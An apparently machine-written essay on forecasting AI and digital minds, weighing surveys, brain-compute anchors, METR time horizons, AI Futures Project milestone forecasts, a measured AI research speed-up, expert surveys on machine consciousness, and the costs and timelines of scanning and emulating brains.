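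The weakest assumption is that the pace of progress stays constant. If a field went 10% of the way in twenty years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years at a steady rate, but only about 16 if the pace had been doubling every five years and continued to do so. Most of Hanson's respondents had noticed no acceleration, so a constant rate was a fair reading of their answers. It was not a fair reading of the 2023 answers, because most of those respondents had noticed some acceleration.

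Hanson preferred this method to asking for a date directly because direct answers are inconsistent, as shown by the different dates people give for tasks and for jobs. He also thinks that people who reason about remote, abstract events trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. But the distance to human level is also remote and abstract. Veterans who know how far their field has come still have to guess how much progress human level requires, because nobody has reached it.

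Hanson also argued against an early surprise. If a single breakthrough could complete the work at any time, an average wait of 200 years would mean a chance of about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If progress consists of many small steps, the total time might vary by only 10% or so, and arrival within five years would be far less likely. Hanson thinks innovation mostly takes small steps, and he cites the distribution of citations among research papers and the gradual improvement of locomotives since about 1800. He may well be right about that, but small steps can still come quickly, and AI's recent progress looks like a fairly smooth trend with a very short doubling time.

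### Matching the computing power of the brain

An older method is to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second and work out when a computer will do as many at an acceptable price. It doesn't require asking anyone about progress. Moravec relied on this comparison in his forecasts for robots.

Joseph Carlsmith made the most careful version of the estimate for Open Philanthropy, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what each signal does, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

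The midpoint of this range depends on the kind of average used, as does the result of combining experts' waiting times. The geometric midpoint, halfway between the exponents, is 10^15. The arithmetic midpoint is (10^13 + 10^17) ÷ 2, or about 5 × 10^16, which is 50 times as much. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a 50-fold increase takes about 5.6 doublings, so the choice of midpoint moves the date by 14 years. The full range, a factor of 10,000, corresponds to 33 years.

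The geometric midpoint suits this range better, because Carlsmith was unsure about the number of zeros. The arithmetic midpoint is about half the upper limit and would hardly change if the lower limit fell from 10^13 to 10^10. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software.

That condition is the method's weak point. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, more than the top of the range, and it did not think like a person. A date for the hardware is at best an early limit on the date for the mind. (Copying a particular brain would also require scanning it, which has a timetable of its own.)

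Ajeya Cotra tried to include the software by estimating how much computation it would take to train it. Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It starts from several biological quantities, or anchors, that might be close to the computation needed for training. The smallest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10^24 operations, assuming 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds (a little over thirty years). The largest is the computation all nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. The anchors in between assume a neural network of roughly brain-like size and differ in how much practice they assume it needs.

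Cotra weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution for the computation required. She then projected how much computation a leading project could afford each year, based on its budget, the price of computing and the efficiency of its algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the project can afford the required computation by then. The median date was about 2050.

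The choice of anchor affects the date far more than the choice of midpoint. If hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, that alone would take about 140 years to cover the gap between 10^24 and 10^41 operations. Also, no law connects the computation that evolution or childhood required with the amount engineers will need. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the childhood figure, yet GPT-4 was not transformative in Cotra's sense.

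In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to trigger the larger change. The original projection did well on budgets and the price of computing, but its worst error was about algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, mainly on the evidence of one paper about a single image-recognition task. Later research put the gain at about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, and 200% a year multiplies it by 59,000. The difference is equivalent to about 30 years of falling hardware prices, so this one input could make a forecast wrong by decades even if its estimate of the brain's computation were right.

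### METR's time horizons

Current forecasts mostly extrapolate measurements of AI systems themselves. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and tracks each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

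p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model completes every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, like freelancers on their first day, so these times overstate how long an employee who knew the project would need.

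Extrapolating the series to a date takes a doubling time d, a current horizon h and a target horizon H:

wait = d × log₂(H/h)

The doubling time has shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the whole series, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, it is 7.4 doublings away from there. A model would reach it in the summer of 2028 at four months per doubling, or in mid-2030 at seven months.

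The starting point is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the faster pace, growth from the low end to the high end would take more than a year. In mid-January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

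The interval is wide because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Since May it has warned that estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. The series thus became less reliable when forecasters were depending on it most.

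Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal amounts of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the horizon thus required little improvement in ability. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed, so the finding casts less doubt on the estimates for recent models.

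A more serious doubt is that METR's software tasks have clear goals that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks that call for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

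*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

If real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, this objection adds only about 20 months to the estimate, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and no fixed number of months will correct for it. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether it will continue.

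### The AI Futures Model in April and August

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Model then simulates how automated coding and research speed up further progress.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) still used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their doubling times because new models had stayed on the fast trend, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.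 At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his estimate about six months earlier.

Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. By August the forecasters doubted that any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will be reached. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

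Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of its excess over 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The current uplift is the least certain of these inputs. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff had reported 4. With the other inputs unchanged, 1.04 gives the spring of 2030 and 4 gives the autumn of 2027.

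After adjusting the full model's results by judgement, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts broadly agree about the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years about the latest. Lifland, who had rightly distrusted an earlier model, allowed for shortages of training data and for mistakes in the model. All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology permits. This is a stronger assumption than the surveys' assumption of no major disruption, because it rules out deliberate slowdowns.

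Kokotajlo's three calculations, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed what they already believed. Because the same person chose the inputs to all three calculations, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be.

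### The 1.7-fold speed-up

In November the forecasters moved their dates again, mainly because of a report by METR. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

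Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurement behind the first figure. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that these findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Arithmetic gives about the same result. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the normal pace of 1, and AI's 80% share of that increase is roughly 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

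The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution could be from about 1.1 to 2.5, and would be 1.3 on the wider data. Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

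A 1.7-fold pace is a much larger change than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case of a doubled pace:

- Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they normally supply half of the growth they must improve three times as fast, and if they supply two-thirds, two and a half times. Cotra uses two to three.
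- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows as the square root of labour when computing is fixed. Two to three times the output then requires four to nine times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough total is a tenfold uplift.

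Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's total. This somewhat supports the reasoning, but staff may overrate how much AI helps them. The square-root rule is also a convenient assumption that nobody has tested at these speeds.

The AI Futures Model had not anticipated such a jump. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore ran several new calculations for the superhuman AI researcher, the AI that would let a company do without human researchers:

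| Calculation | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

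Most of these calculations don't allow for AI speeding up its own development any further, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also all be too early, because nearly all the calculations start from recent data about one company. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all white-collar tasks, though not necessarily at physical work such as mending power lines, will arrive before 2028.

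The last calculation in the table assumes that the speed-up was real, but the very low probability the model gave it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a true 1.7-fold speed-up was 4%, and that METR would report such a speed-up 50% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report would then raise the chance to about 17%. Someone who had little trust in the model to begin with would start with a higher chance and end with a much higher one. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error and reached no strong conclusion, so how much of the surprise to blame on the model remains a matter of judgement.

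Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people should already have expected much of this from what the companies had been reporting, and worries that some are now overreacting. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence for later dates

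A company whose researchers work ten times as fast may still not have AI that can do research. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and METR's staff had no use for the evaluations that models designed.

The two findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up a laboratory by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs while people supply the ideas. But AI's weak judgement counts against extending the trend to a superhuman AI researcher, because a company that dismissed its human staff would need AI to supply the ideas too.

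Defenders of the early dates can reply that METR tested public models, while Anthropic's staff also use unreleased ones. They can also point to preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research would work. However, the tasks had checkable answers, and AI has always been strongest on tasks of that kind.

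The researcher Ege Erdil argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that human-like AI is several decades away, and doubts that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

How far such an explosion can go depends partly on experiments, which need chips as well as ideas. Suppose a research project spends half its time thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI made the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. If experiments took only a quarter of the project's time, the limit would be four times as fast.

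Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the twofold acceleration at Anthropic already rules out the strictest views of this kind, which some economists hold. A limit slightly further on remains plausible, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers can't discover those until someone builds larger computers. METR, however, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That matters for a forecast of 2027, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

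Some early and late forecasts are compatible because they predict different events. Full automation includes physical jobs, which the forecasts for superhuman AI researchers and white-collar work exclude. Someone could accept that AI will replace AI researchers in 2027 and still allow a decade or more for building the robots and factories.

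## Estimating dates for conscious minds and copied brains

Dates for conscious machines come mostly from surveys. METR's time horizons and Anthropic's capability scores measure what AI can do, but no similar series measures how close a machine is to having experiences. Dates for copied brains can be based on measurements, because researchers know how fast they scan tissue and trace neurons.

### What the surveys found

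Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) are possible in principle, and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The median probability that one will exist was 50% by 2050 and only 65% by 2100.

The curve rises by 20 points in the 2030s and by only 15 in the second half of the century. One explanation from the respondents is that many obstacles will be overcome soon, and any that remain will probably be hard. Another is that a catastrophe could end AI development and so prevent digital minds, a risk that accumulates over the decades. Respondents mentioned catastrophe more often than any other barrier. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to leave out major disruptions, so the two surveys' dates rest on different assumptions.

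The groups within the sample disagreed about 2040. Caviola and Saad also asked people to guess their own group's median:

| Group | People | Median chance by 2040 | Average guess of the group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
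| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

More than half of the participants belonged to the two groups with medians near 50%, so the overall 40% depends heavily on whom Caviola and Saad recruited. The professional forecasters gave by far the lowest figure, but there were only seven of them. AI experts thought their colleagues were much more sceptical than they themselves were. Experts may avoid mentioning early dates at work, or the survey may have attracted the less sceptical ones.

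Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong. As with the AI safety leaders, the survey can't separate the effect of selection from that of having thought about the question for longer.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers with papers at leading AI venues, and 825 US adults, when an AI system would have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Among those who had to name a year by which the chance would be 50%, the median was 2050 in both groups.

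Half the respondents instead gave probabilities for fixed years. The median AI researcher in this group put the chance that an AI would have experiences at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, whereas the researchers who named years reached 90% by 2100. The form that asked for years had no "never" option, so even a person who was sure that no AI would ever have experiences had to enter a date. When Dreksler and colleagues asked directly for the probability of "never", the median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. After they fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median dates from the two forms did not differ significantly, but for HLMI the forms' median dates were 17 years apart.

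Both surveys produced a date of 2050, but for different events. Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems with any subjective experience at all. Caviola and Saad included brain simulations but required a capacity for welfare about as great as a human's. The match may also be partly due to people choosing round numbers, since the researchers' median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2030, 2050 and 2100.

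Both surveys predate the AI progress of 2026. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. Caviola and Saad's respondents based their dates partly on when they expected AGI, so in a new round they would probably assign higher odds to the next ten years.

### Whether conscious machines will come before AGI

The median respondent to *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a 27.5% chance that the first digital mind will arrive before AGI. One large group answered 0% or close to it, another answered about 50%, and hardly anyone thought digital minds were likely to come first. The 27.5% estimate allows for the possibility that digital minds are never created. The median respondent gave a 73% chance that they eventually will be, and if they are, the chance that they come before AGI rises to about 38% (27.5 ÷ 73).

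Those who expected AGI before conscious machines pointed out that companies have much stronger incentives to build AGI and that useful work doesn't seem to require conscious experience. If today's models are not conscious, ability without consciousness is already possible. AGI could then help researchers build a conscious machine deliberately.

Other arguments favor digital minds arriving before AGI. AGI may need a robot body to do physical jobs, but a digital mind doesn't need one. A mouse presumably has experiences but can't do human jobs, so experience may take less intelligence than AGI does. A few respondents thought that general intelligence requires emotions, or that conscious systems may already exist. Caviola and Saad note that most of these arguments show only that digital minds *could* come first.

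The 27.5% could also fall without anyone learning anything about consciousness. If people move their dates for AGI earlier but keep the same dates for digital minds, AGI becomes more likely to come first.

### Why nobody can mark these forecasts right or wrong

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a digital mind exists, so nobody will be able to check a forecast of one by 2050 the way they could check a forecast that machines will do every job by then. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely people would be to know it if an AI system had experiences, and the median answer in both groups was 60%. If there is a 50% chance of such a system by 2050, there is a 30% chance that one will exist by then and that people will be able to tell.

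A perfect brain emulation wouldn't settle whether a machine can be conscious, because even people who think experience requires living tissue would expect it to talk about pain exactly as the original person did.

Forecasters therefore get no feedback. Someone who gives a 20% chance by 2030 won't find out whether that was too high, and researchers can't give more weight to forecasters with a good record on such questions, because nobody has one.

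A forecaster can predict an observable event in place of the first digital mind, such as most consciousness researchers agreeing that some computer has experiences. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AGI. But the resulting date is for a change in opinion, which could come decades before or after the first real digital mind.

Opinions about which machines are conscious may also shift as machines improve. One respondent in *Futures with Digital Minds* said that some systems people now judge unconscious would have seemed conscious if they had appeared suddenly five or ten years ago, and compared us to slowly boiling frogs. Human abilities set a reasonably stable threshold for AGI, but consciousness has no comparable threshold, so people can keep asking for one more sign of it.

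### How a theory of consciousness limits the probability

The chance of a digital mind by a given year is the product of two probabilities:

P(digital mind by year T) = P(computers can have experiences) × P(someone builds a suitable one by T, if they can)

The first factor doesn't depend on the year, so it sets a ceiling that the whole curve can never pass. Suppose two forecasters agree completely about technology, but one is 90% sure that computers can have experiences and the other only 40% sure:

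| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone builds a suitable system, if computers can have experiences | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Forecaster with a 90% ceiling | 27% | 63% | 81% |
| Forecaster with a 40% ceiling | 12% | 28% | 36% |

The first forecaster's median falls in the 2050s. The second has no median date, and faster AI progress can't change that. If such a person is asked in a survey for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, their answer won't reflect what they believe.

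The high ceiling comes from functionalism, the view that experience depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Caviola and Saad's respondents cited a well-known argument for it. In it, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that takes in and sends out exactly the same signals. The rest of your brain can't detect the difference, so you behave as before. The surgeons then replace your other neurons one by one. If experience needs biology, yours must have faded or stopped along the way, even though you kept describing the colour of the sky and the pain in your back. Functionalists find this too strange to believe.

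The argument doesn't prove its conclusion. The surgeons preserved the brain organisation that produces the patient's reports, so the reports would continue whether or not the experience did. Someone who thinks metabolism or chemistry matters will also reject the premise that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does. And the argument concerns a brain made of chips, while most forecasts concern programs running on ordinary computers. The philosopher John Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and a simulated brain might likewise have no experience. Some respondents rated neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits physically resemble neurons, above brain simulations for this reason.

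Biological views are also incomplete, because nobody has identified what living tissue contributes to experience that a machine couldn't. Their defenders can answer that every conscious being we know of is alive, and that functionalists haven't said which organisation is enough for consciousness either. Neither side can currently show that the other is wrong, which is a reason to distrust ceilings close to 0% or 100%.

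The median ceiling of 90% looks high compared with philosophers' views. Caviola and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, the most popular view. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a dualist, who thinks experience is not physical, can still believe that the right computer would have it. Even so, a sample with a larger share of sceptical philosophers would probably produce a lower ceiling and a later median, or no median.

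The ceiling on these estimates also depends on the type of machine. The median chance that some brain simulation could have experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. Yet respondents gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulation only 15%, because companies are already building machine-learning systems on a huge scale. If biology is necessary, people might still grow conscious artificial successors from living cells, but these wouldn't be digital minds, and neither survey includes estimates of when they might arrive.

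### From a brain to a running copy

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the usual method for dating whole brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap. They broke the project into the technologies needed to scan a brain, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a computer. Emulation can't arrive until all of these technologies have. Sarma and colleagues attribute to the roadmap an estimate of about a 50% chance of success by 2064. That date is secondhand, so it's worth checking against the roadmap before quoting it.

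*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's distinction between emulation and simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

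To scan a dead brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest volume mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord |
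| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³, or less than a millionth of the brain |

The newest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly. The Janelia research campus, Google and their partners presented this map of the fly's brain and central nervous system in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) illustrate it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*.

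Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in 2018 and 19 minutes a few years later, with better AI. The whole fly brain still needed 33 person-years of proofreading. At the same rate, a mouse brain, which has 500 times as many neurons, would need 16,500 person-years, and a human brain about 20 million. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more tangled than a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

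**Inferring how each cell behaves.** A connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or how easily a neuron fires. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that synapses that look alike can behave differently, depending on their molecules and the rest of the cell. Adjusting a model until it matches recorded activity isn't enough to determine these properties, because many different settings produce the same activity.

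Kording and colleagues want to train a machine-learning system to predict a cell's behaviour from detailed images of its structure and molecules. It would learn from pieces of tissue that researchers had tested alive and then imaged. It would need enough examples of each kind of synapse and cell, but not recordings from every circuit. Far fewer of these paired examples exist today than the system would need. The approach could also fail because a preserved brain may have lost chemical states that mattered. Kording and colleagues propose testing it first on the retina, since its inputs and outputs are well known.

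Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986. Forty years later, models reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but none comes close to matching the worm on every measure that Zanichelli and colleagues scored. Few people have worked on the problem, so forty years is not a fair estimate for a well-funded project, but the delay is a good reason not to assume that an emulation will follow soon after a map.

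**Running the model** used to be the most discussed obstacle and is now probably the smallest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain of simplified neurons needs one or two terabytes of memory, which a handful of the largest AI chips can hold. A human brain would need between 4,500 and 9,000 such chips at the same memory per neuron. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer, but nobody has the measurements to put into such a model. Computing could again become a serious obstacle if an emulation needs much finer detail.

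### Virtual flies in 2026

On 8 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems (2026) announced an "uploaded" fly with 91% behaviour accuracy. The fly's brain model used only the wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a very simple rule for when neurons fire. In the demonstration, the fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate.

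Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the model's limits. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The team chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect the body, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The virtual fly's vision barely influences what it does.

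Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic movement can be misleading. They connected a worm's neural wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although no fly's brain was involved. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* notes that the result appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, lifelike walking is therefore evidence of a simulation at best.

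The better test compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. 许's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a team at Janelia presented such a comparison in November. The team linked each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, its steering neurons showed patterns similar to those in living flies. When they activated those neurons directly, the virtual fly turned. A worm's wiring could not pass this test because it has no fly steering neurons to compare. The result covers one behaviour, and a full emulation would have to pass the same kind of test for every behaviour.

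The Decoder's *startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by early 2028. That looks very unlikely if Eon means a copy of a real mouse's wiring. The largest finished map covers 0.2% of a mouse brain, and current projects aim for 2–3%.

### How long it would take to scan a human brain

Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, supply the numbers for the scanning step. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200,000 mm³. The fastest electron microscope they compare costs $500,000 and should image 0.3 mm³ a month, or 3.6 mm³ a year. One machine would therefore need

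1,200,000 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 333,000 years

A hundred million dollars buys 200 of these microscopes, which together would take 1,667 years. To finish in ten years on the same budget, they would have to work 167 times as fast, which is about 7.4 doublings in speed (log₂ 167).

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. In Collins and colleagues' comparison, a 2020 system imaged 0.0278 mm³ a month with microscopes at half the price, so speed per dollar rose 5.4-fold in four years, doubling every 20 months. Kording and colleagues give rough figures for how many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a dollar buys. That number rose 65-fold from a standard microscope in 2018 to the 2024 model in the calculation above, doubling every year. If the comparison ends instead with a commercial multi-beam microscope from 2025, the increase is tenfold, a doubling every 25 months. Electrical recordings from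 living brains have grown more slowly, doubling in scale about every seven years.

| Doubling time | Ten-year scan could begin | Scan ends |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2031 | 2041 |
| 20 months | 2036 | 2046 |
| 25 months | 2039 | 2049 |
| 7 years | 2076 | 2086 |

Each of the microscope trends rests on two machines, and the 0.3 mm³ a month is a projection, so the table shows how much the date depends on these figures and shouldn't be used as a forecast. It also covers only one of four steps. Someone would also have to cut the slices without losing any and store about 200 exabytes of images, which would cost $2.3 billion at 2023 prices.

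Buying more microscopes could replace the doublings. About 33,000 of today's microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years and would cost $17 billion. The largest technology companies each spend more than that on data centres in a year. A forecast that extrapolates only the technology therefore assumes that nobody will spend that much on a human connectome.

Expansion microscopy could also help. Researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. By Kording and colleagues' figures, the fastest light microscopes already image about 15 times as many voxels per dollar as the electron microscope in the calculation, equivalent to almost four doublings. The method also preserves the molecular labels required for the inference step. Nobody has yet built a fast enough system at the required resolution, and a human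 brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long.

### What AI could speed up

AI has already made tracing much cheaper. Collins and colleagues cite a program called RoboEM that corrects tracing errors at about one four-hundredth of the cost of human annotators and makes roughly as many mistakes as they do. Because tracing happens entirely on computers, better AI can speed it up directly. Proofreading may stop being an obstacle long before anyone has a human brain to trace.

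Scanning would benefit less. If AI researchers halved the 20-month doubling time from the start of 2027, the remaining doublings would take under five years instead of more than nine. The ten-year scan could then begin in late 2031 instead of 2036, but it would still take ten years unless someone bought more machines.

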